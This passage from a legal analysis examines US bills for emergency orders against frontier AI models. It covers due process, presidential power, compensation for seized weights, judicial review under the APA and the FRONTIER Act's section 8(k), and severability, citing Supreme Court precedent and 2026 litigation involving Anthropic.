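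Under the second rule, an order against a flagship model might also stop its successor and a range of small, harmless models, because companies often use one model's answers to train the next. The Secretary would not have to find that any of these other models was dangerous. Congress could require the Secretary to list the derived models covered, or exempt those too weak to pose the risk described in the order.

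The rule does little about copies outside the developer's control. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. An unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights would usually be free to keep using them. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that action after a model's release will not always work, particularly with open-source models.

### Acting first and hearing later

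The Supreme Court has long allowed the government to act before a hearing when public safety requires it. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), health officials demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten, and the storage company refused to hand them over. The Court held that officials could seize and destroy dangerous food without a prior hearing, because the owner could later sue for damages if the food had been good.

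*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is a closer match for an AI emergency order. Federal inspectors could shut a mine immediately if it created an imminent danger to the public. The operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and the order expired after 30 days unless the government held an informal hearing. The Court found these procedures sufficient, partly because the law gave inspectors specific criteria for deciding when to act.

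A valid suspension can become unconstitutional if the hearing comes too late. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness racing trainer for 15 days after his horse tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, but held that he was entitled to a prompt one afterwards. State law did not guarantee one, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether it was justified.

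The FRONTIER Act's timetable would probably satisfy these cases. Its 30-day limit for a decision resembles the mining law's, and in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) the Court allowed up to 90 days between a suspended bank officer's request for a hearing and the decision. A developer might lose far more money than the mine operators did, but a model that could kill thousands of people would also give the government a stronger reason to act. The loose definition of "imminent" is the weakest point, since *Hodel* relied on specific criteria.

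The AI Kill Switch Act is easier to challenge. If the Homeland Security Secretary does not answer a petition within five days, the petition counts as denied, so a company might never get a reason. An order under the act also has no end date. The company could go to court, which may be enough for the statute to survive a challenge, but a time limit and a duty to give reasons would make it much more likely to survive. The 2024 model act would need a hearing clause for individual companies whose permits the government suspends or whose weights it seizes.

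### The rulings on Anthropic's designation

Two court rulings in 2026 concerned government action against an AI company without a prior hearing. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department (which the administration now calls the Department of War) use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude it from defense contracts.

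On March 26, in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, federal district judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction. She found that Anthropic was likely to win on its due process claim, because the government had given it no notice or chance to respond before acting. She also found that the company was likely to show that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech.

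The department had also relied on a second procurement statute, and challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit. The statute normally requires notice and allows 30 days to respond, but an agency can delay the notice for urgent national security reasons. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation made under this statute while the case continued. It gave more weight to the military's control over its AI technology during an armed conflict than to the financial harm to one company. It did not decide whether Anthropic had received adequate notice.

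Both rulings were preliminary, so a drafter should check how the cases ended before relying on either. They also concerned government purchasing, while an emergency order would stop a company from using its own model or selling it to anyone. A developer's interest in a hearing would therefore be at least as strong as in those cases.

The dispute also suggests how judges might test a claim that there was no time for notice. The President had given the Defense Department six months to phase out Anthropic's products, which is hard to reconcile with a danger too urgent to allow notice and a response. The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring the Secretary to explain in writing why notice was impossible.

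### Presidential power without a new statute

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him the power to do so. Courts now usually follow Justice Jackson's concurrence in that case, under which a President's power is strongest with authorization from Congress, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will.

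An emergency order under the 2024 model act or the FRONTIER Act would have the authorization that Truman lacked. Without such a law, a President trying to stop a model would have to rely on older statutes. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the Defense Production Act, export regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) among the most promising authorities. Lawfare, a legal publication, is more skeptical about using existing authorities to make companies submit models for vetting. It says courts would probably reject a stretched reading of IEEPA and the Defense Production Act is unlikely to provide a stable basis.

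*Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) supports the skeptics. President Trump had declared emergencies and imposed tariffs under IEEPA, which lets a President "regulate" imports. In February the Supreme Court held, six to three, that this language did not authorize tariffs. Declaring an emergency did not broaden the statute's meaning.

The same approach would limit the catch-all in the 2024 model act, since a court would probably read it in light of the specific powers listed before it. Officials might use it to disconnect a data center from the internet, for example, but it would be a weak basis for taking over the company. Drafters should list any specific power they expect the government to need.

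### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the only means by which any federal official, "including the President", could limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If a President used another method for that purpose, his legal authority would be at its weakest under Jackson's test, and the developer could sue to stop the action. The clause addresses a concern about presidential power. One lecture from the Institute for Law & AI argues that AI crises will expand the President's emergency powers.

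In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos models were off the public market for a time after the Commerce Department issued export-control directives based on national security, according to Paul, Weiss. It is unclear whether the clause would have prevented this. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, Anthropic could have argued that the department had to follow section 8. The government would have replied that it was acting on a different ground, controlling foreign access to a sensitive technology.

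The outcome would depend on the government's actual reasons, and courts are reluctant to question whether a claim of national security is sincere. In other fields, they occasionally question the government's stated reasons. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, but the challengers had unusually good evidence.

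Officials who openly claim an imminent catastrophe must follow section 8's procedure, so the wording gives them an incentive to cite a lesser or vaguer danger and try another law with fewer protections. Congress could remove this incentive by making section 8 exclusive for any order that stops a model's domestic release on safety or security grounds, with listed exceptions such as ordinary export controls.

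The clause also conflicts with the AI Kill Switch Act. Under section 8, no other law authorizes such an action unless it "expressly refers to this section", and the Kill Switch Act contains no such reference. Orders under that Act respond to an incident that has already occurred, so the Homeland Security Secretary could claim a different ground for them. But officials would rarely shut down a model after an incident unless they feared another one. If Congress passed both bills, it should add the reference. A later Congress could override the clause without the reference, because the Supreme Court recognized in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that an earlier statute cannot dictate how a later Congress expresses itself.

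Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General can seek an injunction when a developer breaks its own safety framework. In a serious case, the government would naturally mention an imminent danger, and the developer could then argue that section 8 excludes the injunction. A one-line exception for the rest of the Act would fix this smaller problem.

### Compensation for seized weights

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. This requirement matters most for the 2024 model act's power to seize weights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under this clause. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it required compensation when the government took part of raisin growers' crops to support prices.

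If officials took all copies of a model's weights, or encrypted them and kept the key, the developer would have a strong claim under *Horne*. If they only copied the weights, the developer would mainly have lost secrecy, which is closer to *Monsanto*. Officials would normally need a warrant to enter a company's building for either purpose, unless there was no time to get one.

The government would argue that it owes no compensation for removing a public danger. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court denied compensation for oil facilities in Manila that the Army had destroyed as Japanese forces approached. The argument would be strong if the weights were about to enable an attack, weak if the agency had made a mistake, and weaker still if the government began using the model itself.

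An order to stop using a model is less likely to require compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month halt to building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts instead consider the economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer keeps its weights, so a single 90-day order would probably not require compensation. Years of renewals would strengthen the developer's claim.

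A right to compensation does not normally prevent a seizure. The developer would have to sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, and for a leading model the amount could reach billions of dollars. Congress could limit that cost by requiring officials to use the least intrusive measure that works. For example, they might seal the weights in the developer's own data center and deposit the key with a court, which would return it when the order ended.

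## Appeals and review by the courts

The 2024 model act and the FRONTIER Act set their own rules for court challenges. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the two Senate bills have none, and the Center for AI Policy's summary of its 2025 act mentions none. When a statute has no such rules, a developer can normally sue under the APA, which is more favorable to developers than the FRONTIER Act on several points.

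### Suing under a bill that does not mention courts

Section 702 of the APA lets a person sue over agency action that has wronged or "adversely affected" them. A developer that cannot release its model clearly qualifies. A competitor may too, since in *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940) the Supreme Court let a radio station contest the FCC's decision to license a rival in the same area. Other businesses may also try to sue. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a legal technology firm, Legion LegalTech, sued over the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public.

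People who fear a model have a much harder time in court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed the abortion drug mifepristone challenged the agency's decisions to make it easier to get. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the case because the doctors did not prescribe the drug and could not show that the decisions injured them. Someone worried that a newly licensed model might help a terrorist would probably fail for the same reason. That person also could not easily force the agency to stop a model, because under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) courts presume that they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce. Court review therefore mostly favors release, which strengthens the case for giving an express right to appeal to an official like the public-interest deputy in the 2024 model act.

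A licensing law can also limit who may sue. The law on nuclear licenses allows only a "party aggrieved" to go to court. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Texas could not challenge a license to store nuclear waste within its borders, because the state had sent comments to the commission but had not become a party to the proceeding.

Under the default rules, an AI developer can usually sue in the federal district where it is based or in Washington, D.C., and has six years to do so. It must wait for final agency action, but it need not use every appeal inside the agency first. In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the Supreme Court allowed a real estate developer barred from the housing department's programs to sue without first asking the Secretary to review the decision, because neither the statute nor the department's rules required him to do so.

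*Darby* largely settles when a developer could sue under the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. A developer "may request" the Commerce Secretary's review of a prohibition, so it could go straight to court unless regulations made the review compulsory and suspended the prohibition in the meantime. If it did request review, a court would probably not treat the prohibition as final until the Secretary answered. A developer would thus have to choose between suing immediately and waiting up to 90 days for the Secretary, who might lift the prohibition.

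Courts could probably review a prohibition, though the government might argue that they cannot, because the Under Secretary "may" prohibit deployment and the Secretary may change the result as he "considers appropriate". The APA excludes from review decisions that the law commits entirely to an agency's discretion. But in *Weyerhaeuser v. Fish and Wildlife Service* (2018), a dispute over habitat for an endangered frog, the Supreme Court held that courts could review a decision made under a statute that also used "may", because the statute specified what the agency had to consider. The bill's test of "insufficiently mitigated" risks gives judges a standard at least as clear.

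Even a developer with a good case may need relief before the court decides it. Section 705 of the APA lets a court postpone, or stay, agency action during a lawsuit. Judges weigh the factors in *Nken v. Holder* (2009): whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would harm others, and what the public interest requires. A stay helps most against a prohibition, because the developer may then release its model. It does little under a true licensing system, because suspending the refusal of a license does not grant one, and the developer would still have to wait.

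### Demands backed by daily fines

Under the Risk Evaluation Act, a developer would have no refusal to appeal, but it could challenge a demand for its model weights. The best precedent is *Sackett v. EPA* (2012). Michael and Chantell Sackett had put dirt and rock on their lot in Idaho to build a house. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told them that the lot contained protected wetlands, ordered them to restore it, and refused them a hearing. The government said the couple risked fines of up to $75,000 a day. The agency argued that they could not sue until it took them to court. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that they could, because the order already imposed a duty and the Clean Water Act did not rule out a suit.

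A developer that refuses to hand over its weights would face penalties of at least $1 million a day under the Risk Evaluation Act, so its position would resemble the Sacketts'. The government would reply that a request for materials is only a step in a testing program. That argument would be strong if the request were an email from a staff member, but weak if it were a signed demand with a deadline.

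Delay is harder to challenge. Section 706(1) of the APA lets courts compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed", but *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) limits this to specific actions that the law requires. The bill would require the Energy Department to give each participant a formal report on the test results, so a developer could sue to get one. But the bill sets no deadline for the report, and a court would be reluctant to set one itself.

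The 2025 model act's emergency provisions include compensation for innocent parties, according to the Center for AI Policy. Unless the statute sends those claims elsewhere, a company seeking more than $10,000 would normally have to bring them in the Court of Federal Claims while separately contesting the emergency action in a district court.

### From the appeals board to court in the 2024 model act

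As Mowshowitz describes the 2024 model act, a company that loses before the appeals board can go to court. He gives no special standard for reviewing permit decisions, so the APA's standard would presumably apply. The act should specify whether a company must appeal to the board before suing. Under *Darby*, that step is optional unless the law expressly requires it, and a company that expects to lose before the board would skip it.

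The act sets a special standard for rules that make a definition or scoring criterion stricter. A court may not weaken such a rule or set it aside without "clear and convincing evidence" either that doing so will not pose major security risks or that the rule exceeded the Administrator's authority. Mowshowitz's first instinct was that a judge would laugh at this. On reflection, he noted that the clause was narrow, since it covers only changes toward strictness, and he found the two exceptions reasonable, though he did not love the clause.

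The first exception requires a challenger to prove that a future risk is absent. If the agency raised the passing score from 70 to 90 without giving a reason, a court would strike down the rule under the APA. Under the model act, the developer would also have to prove that returning to 70 poses no major risk, which may be impossible even if the agency picked 90 at random.

The second exception has a different flaw. It applies "clear and convincing," a standard of proof for disputed facts, to the legal question of whether an official had authority. A court would probably decide that question as it would any other question of law. It would also very likely treat an unconstitutional rule as beyond the Administrator's authority, because otherwise the clause could force judges to enforce the rule.

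Another provision lets the Administrator put a rule into effect without the waiting period in the Congressional Review Act, usually 60 days for major rules, if the delay would leave a major security risk uncontained. Courts probably could not review the finding of a major risk, although Mowshowitz understood that they could. The Congressional Review Act bars judicial review of any "determination" made under it, and the model act has the Administrator make the finding under that law. A developer could still challenge the rule, but perhaps not the decision to skip the wait.

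### Section 8(k) of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has by far the most detailed rules on appeals and court review, but they apply only to emergency orders. An assessor that loses its license would therefore rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA).

| Paragraph of section 8(k) | Rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | No review of a provisional order before a final order | The developer could probably sue at once, as in *Sackett* |
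| (2) | Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must hurry and set a schedule within 10 days | Any proper district court, with no fixed timetable |
| (3) | Filing suit does not suspend the order unless the court so orders | The same |
| (4) | The court may set aside or stay a final order only on the grounds listed | More grounds; a stay requires only likely success and the other *Nken* factors |
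| (5) | No challenge to a final order's validity in enforcement proceedings | The defendant could often raise one |
| (6) | 30 days to appeal from a final judgment to the D.C. Circuit | 60 days when the government is a party |
| (7) | Courts stay open to some constitutional claims | Courts stay open to all of them |

Under paragraph (1), a developer that asks for an administrative hearing delays its access to court. It may wait about six weeks for a final order that it can challenge, instead of as little as 11 days. But without the hearing it would lose the right to see the Secretary's evidence, so few developers would choose to skip it.

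The exclusive court would build up experience and prevent conflicting rulings over an emergency order. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, for example, produced one ruling in San Francisco and a different one in Washington, under different statutes. Paragraph (7) partly undoes these advantages because it preserves the jurisdiction of "a court of the United States", which can be any federal court. A developer arguing that Congress gave the Secretary too much power could therefore file in California or Texas.

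The 10-day deadline is for setting a schedule, and the bill sets no deadline for a decision. A final order lasts 90 days, so a judge who took four months would rule after it had expired. The expiry would probably not end the case, because each renewal counts as a new final order and courts may decide disputes that are likely to recur but too short-lived for full review. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court applied this rule to government contracts that had ended, because two years was too short to finish the litigation. The developer's loss would continue while the case was pending, which makes a stay more important.

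Under paragraph (4) of the bill, a court may "stay" a final order only if it "determines" that the order is unlawful, although paragraph (3) seems to preserve the court's usual power to grant stays. Read literally, paragraph (4) requires a judge who thinks the developer will probably win to leave the order in force until the case is over. A court might read "determines" to include a preliminary finding, since otherwise a stay would give the developer almost nothing beyond what it gets by winning the case. The drafters could settle this by deleting "or stay" from paragraph (4) and naming the *Nken* factors.

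Paragraph (4) also repeats only the first item in the APA's list of grounds for setting agency action aside. It leaves out the items on constitutional rights, excess of statutory authority, failure to follow required procedure, and lack of substantial evidence. Courts would probably reject a government argument that Congress meant to exclude these grounds, because the copied item ends with "otherwise not in accordance with law". The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. NextWave* (2003) that these words mean any law, not only the law that the agency administers. In that case, the commission had violated bankruptcy law by canceling a bankrupt company's wireless licenses for missed payments.

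The missing item on evidence matters even less in the D.C. Circuit, which held in *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Board of Governors* (1984) that a decision without substantial evidence behind it is also arbitrary. Still, copying the whole list would have no downside and would prevent arguments over the omission.

The section also has no rule for how the court should handle classified evidence. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the government's revocation of two foreign pilots' certificates on security grounds. The court examined the classified evidence without showing it to the pilots and upheld the revocations. A developer might face the same treatment in court even though the bill entitles it to "all information" at the administrative hearing, so the bill should set one rule for both proceedings.

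### Provisional orders that lapse

A provisional order can last up to 45 days. If the Secretary then lets it lapse, withdraws it or loses the hearing, no final order will be issued. Paragraph (1) bars court review "before a final order has been issued", so no judge would ever examine the merits of the provisional order. At the $10 million a day assumed in the earlier revocation example, a developer could lose $450 million over the 45 days.

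The government normally cannot escape review just by withdrawing an order. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had put Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, on the No Fly List, removed him during his lawsuit, and said it would not put him back based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let the suit continue because the government had not shown that it would not repeat the conduct. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic even less assurance when it rescinded the export controls in June 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, it reserved "the right to reevaluate". *Fikre* would help someone challenging those controls, but not a developer under a lapsed provisional order, because the case only helps plaintiffs whose claims the court had power to hear at the start.

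Damages are also unlikely. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue federal officers for damages over retaliation for protected speech unless Congress has authorized the suit, and the FRONTIER Act does not authorize such suits.

Paragraph (7) preserves claims that section 8 itself, or "the structure or authority of the Secretary under this Act", violates the Constitution. A developer could therefore argue immediately that Congress may not block access to the courts this way. It is much less clear whether the developer could also argue that the Secretary suspended its model because its chief executive had criticized the President, since that would challenge one use of the statute rather than the statute itself. The developer could reply that the Secretary has no "authority" to retaliate, but on that reading paragraph (7) would cover every constitutional claim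 and its list would have little purpose.

The distinction closely follows *Axon v. FTC* (2023). Axon was facing an FTC case over a merger when it sued in district court, arguing that the commission's structure was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court allowed the suit because the alleged injury was having to undergo an illegitimate proceeding, which a later appeal could not undo. An ordinary complaint about how the agency handles a case must usually wait for that appeal.

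The Court in *Axon* applied three considerations from *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994): whether sending the claim through the agency would cut off all meaningful review, whether the claim is separate from what the agency decides, and whether it lies outside the agency's expertise. In *Thunder Basin*, a mining company wanted a court to rule on a labor dispute before the mine regulator acted. The Court made the company wait, partly because an appeals court would eventually hear its arguments.

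If a final order follows, the FRONTIER Act only delays judicial review for the developer, and *Thunder Basin* supports allowing that delay. If no final order follows, the developer never gets review, and *Webster v. Doe* (1988) is more relevant. In that case, the Central Intelligence Agency had fired an employee after he disclosed that he was gay. The statute let the Director dismiss any employee whenever he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable, which left courts no standard for reviewing the decision under the statute. But the Supreme Court let the man's constitutional claims proceed. It would not read a law as barring all judicial review of such claims unless Congress had made that intent very clear, and it warned that barring all review would raise a serious constitutional question.

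The *Webster* presumption is weaker here than it was for the CIA, because Congress would have written an express bar and list of exceptions. A court could stretch the word "authority" to cover retaliation, hold the bar unconstitutional as applied to a lapsed order, or conclude that Congress intended the bar to apply and dismiss the case. The stretched reading seems the most likely, because judges prefer a strained interpretation to a constitutional ruling, but no precedent settles the question.

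*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls due process concerns about AI approval systems negligible. That is too optimistic for a provisional order that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and never reach a judge, though it may be right for an ordinary license with an appeal at the end. The Center for American Progress wants judicial review and access to the courts whenever the executive branch tries to restrict a model, and the July text falls short of this.

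Banking law has a better rule, under which a regulator can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice immediately, and the bank then has ten days to ask a federal district court to set aside, limit or suspend the temporary order. The FRONTIER Act could adopt this rule and require the judge to give great weight to the Secretary's account of the danger. If Congress wants to prevent judicial review during the emergency, it could at least let the developer sue within 60 days after a provisional order ends, and add "or any order issued under it" after "this section" in paragraph (7).

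### Defenses in an enforcement case

The remaining way to reach a judge is to disobey the order and wait for the government to sue. Under the FRONTIER Act, the civil penalty for disobeying is up to $10 million a day, willful violators risk prison, and the court "shall" order compliance once the government shows a violation. Paragraph (5) bars the developer from contesting the validity of a final order in that suit.

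The Supreme Court allowed a similar bar during the Second World War. Albert Yakus, a Boston meat dealer, was convicted of selling beef above the government's maximum price. The price control law gave sellers 60 days to protest a price to the Administrator and then let them appeal to a special court, but it did not let them argue in a criminal trial that the price was invalid. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Court upheld his conviction because the separate route had given him a fair chance to object.

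The FRONTIER Act offers a similar route for final orders and sets no short filing deadline, so paragraph (5) would probably survive in civil cases. Its use in a prosecution is less certain. The paragraph bars reexamination in "an action" under the enforcement subsection, which may or may not include a criminal case. If it does, prosecutors would have to show that the defendant had a real opportunity for review. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the government could not convict men of returning after deportation when flaws in the deportation hearing had denied them any court review of the order.

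Courts also read such bars narrowly. Adamo Wrecking, a demolition company, was charged with breaking an asbestos rule that the EPA called an "emission standard". The Clean Air Act did not let defendants contest the validity of an emission standard in a criminal trial. But in *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court let the company argue that the rule was not an emission standard, because it told workers how to do a job but set no limit on emissions.

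An AI developer could use the same argument against a late order. The Secretary may issue a final order only while a provisional one is in effect. If the Secretary signed the final order on day 46, after the provisional order had expired, the developer could argue that the document is not a "final order", and *Adamo* suggests that an enforcement court should consider that argument.

Paragraph (5) also has a gap, because it does not mention provisional orders. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a chiropractic office sued over unwanted advertising by fax. The Federal Communications Commission declared that the law did not cover faxes received through online services. The trial judge thought he had to follow that reading because another statute gave the appeals courts exclusive power to review the commission's orders. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that a trial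 court in an enforcement case must decide for itself whether an agency has read the law correctly, unless Congress expressly says otherwise.

Congress would have expressly barred this defense for final orders. For a provisional order, the government would rely on paragraph (1), under which no court may "review" it. The developer would answer that raising a defense is different from seeking review, and that the drafters knew how to bar defenses when they wanted to. *McLaughlin* concerned an agency's general reading of a statute, and an order addressed to one company may be different. But if the government won this argument, a developer could owe $450 million for ignoring a 45-day order that it never had a chance to contest in court, a result that *Yakus* does not support.

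The D.C. Circuit has upheld a law under which a company must disobey an order before it can challenge it in court, but that law limits penalties in a way the FRONTIER Act does not. The EPA can order a company to clean up a toxic waste site, and the company generally cannot sue first. In *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010), the court found no violation of due process. A company could refuse to comply, a judge would then examine the order, and the company would pay penalties only if it had refused without sufficient cause. Adding a good-faith defense for provisional orders would bring the FRONTIER Act much closer to that precedent.

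### What courts decide for themselves after Loper Bright

For forty years under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright* ended that practice, and judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may consider the agency's view, especially if it is consistent and draws on expertise, but they need not follow it.

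Agencies keep some latitude after *Loper Bright*. A statute can expressly give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term or to do what is "appropriate". The court then checks that the delegation is constitutional, that the agency stayed within its limits and that it gave sound reasons. Courts also still defer to an agency's findings of fact. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a dispute over nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that courts should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and *Loper Bright* did not change that rule.

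| Question in an AI case | Who has the last word |
|---|---|
| Does an "imminent" risk include a disaster expected in five years? | The court |
| Did the Secretary follow the bill's hearing procedure? | The court |
| Do the tests show that the model helps make a pathogen? | The agency, if the evidence reasonably supports its finding |
| Would a ban on one use be enough, or is a full suspension necessary? | The agency, if it gives good reasons |
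| What is an "extremely high-concern" system under the 2024 model act? | The agency, within the limits that Congress set |

The test in the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act raises questions of both law and fact. A court would decide for itself whether "insufficiently mitigated" risks include the theft of weights. If they do, it would largely defer to the Under Secretary on how easily a thief could remove a model's safeguards. Vague wording no longer lets the agency decide what the phrase covers, so a drafter who wants that result should give the agency express power to define the phrase by rule.

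The 2024 model act tries to do this for the whole statute by instructing courts to interpret it "broadly". This could help the agency in a close case, but it does not give the agency the power to interpret the statute. If Congress went too far the other way and let the agency stop any model that it "deems" dangerous, the statute would begin to resemble the one in *Webster*, and a developer would have almost nothing but the Constitution to rely on in court.

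Loper Bright makes legal errors riskier for an agency that must move quickly. Mark and Scher expect approval regulation to survive First Amendment challenges and see slow agency procedure as the larger obstacle. If a court rejects an agency's reading after a year of rulemaking, the agency may have to start again while models advance. Precise definitions in the statute reduce that risk, although Congress may then have to update them.

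### Severability

The 2024 model act's severability clause, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full, covers what happens to the rest of the act if a court finds part of it unconstitutional. The clause begins with a warning that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. The rest of the act stays in force unless that would be "counterproductive" for reducing major security risks. If striking a portion would leave the act ineffective, courts "should amend that portion" to reduce those risks as far as the Constitution permits.

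Matt Mittelsteadt, a critic of the act, took the clause to mean almost literally that AI is too scary for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz first reacted similarly but came to defend the clause. He pointed out that it is weaker than a standard one because the rest of the act would be kept only when keeping it helps. On amending, he thought courts should try to carry out what Congress intended.

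Mowshowitz's example was *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), in which the Supreme Court upheld the Affordable Care Act's penalty for going without health insurance because it could treat the penalty as a tax. He argued that if the Court had found that the penalty was not a tax, the sensible result would have been to turn it into one, leaving Congress free to change the law again. He accepted that the legal system does not allow this by default and that he might be misunderstanding something.

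A court that amended a statute would be legislating, a power the Constitution assigns to Congress. Judges can choose between two plausible readings of a text, as they did in *NFIB*, and can refuse to apply a provision to certain cases. But there are usually many constitutional ways to replace an invalid rule. If a court struck down the act's license for publishing weights, the substitute might be a 30-day delay, a security rating or a ban covering only biology models. Picking one requires a policy judgment, and voters could not hold the judge responsible for it.

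Courts have long been reluctant to rewrite laws or make administrative decisions. In *United States v. Reese* (1876), the Supreme Court refused to add limiting words to an overbroad criminal law on voting, partly because legislatures would otherwise pass sweeping laws and leave judges to work out who could be punished. The problem remains even when Congress assigns such work to a court. Congress had let a court in Washington decide afresh whether a radio license served the public interest, but in *Federal Radio Commission v. General Electric* (1930) the Supreme Court held that this was administrative work and that it had no power to review the result. A court asked to redesign an AI permit would have the same objection.

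The Supreme Court comes closest to amending a statute when it disables the words that cause a constitutional violation. In *Arthrex*, it stopped enforcing the provision that kept the Patent Office's Director from reviewing patent judges' decisions, and removing that one restriction was enough to fix the violation.

An ordinary severability clause provides that if a court holds any provision or application invalid, the rest stays in force. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid money for refusing to expand the program. Relying on such a clause in the Social Security Act, the Court blocked that threat and left the rest of the expansion in force. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), it struck down an exception to the robocall ban for calls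 to collect government debt but kept the ban, and the lead opinion said that courts should normally follow severability clauses.

Neither the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act nor the Risk Evaluation Act has a severability clause. Even without one, courts usually presume that the rest of a law survives when they strike down part of it. A clause makes that result more predictable, but it cannot preserve provisions that do not work alone. For example, if a court struck down the Under Secretary's power to prohibit a model, the criminal penalty for defying a prohibition would no longer apply to anything.

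Congress can achieve most of the model act's aims even if a court strikes down part of the statute, by including a fallback in the text. The Gramm–Rudman–Hollings budget law of 1985 gave the Comptroller General a central role in automatic spending cuts and included a backup procedure in case a court struck down that role. The Supreme Court did so in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), and the backup, under which Congress would vote on the cuts, took effect. An AI statute could similarly provide that if a court holds that the agency may not impose fines itself, the Attorney General may sue for the same amounts before a jury.
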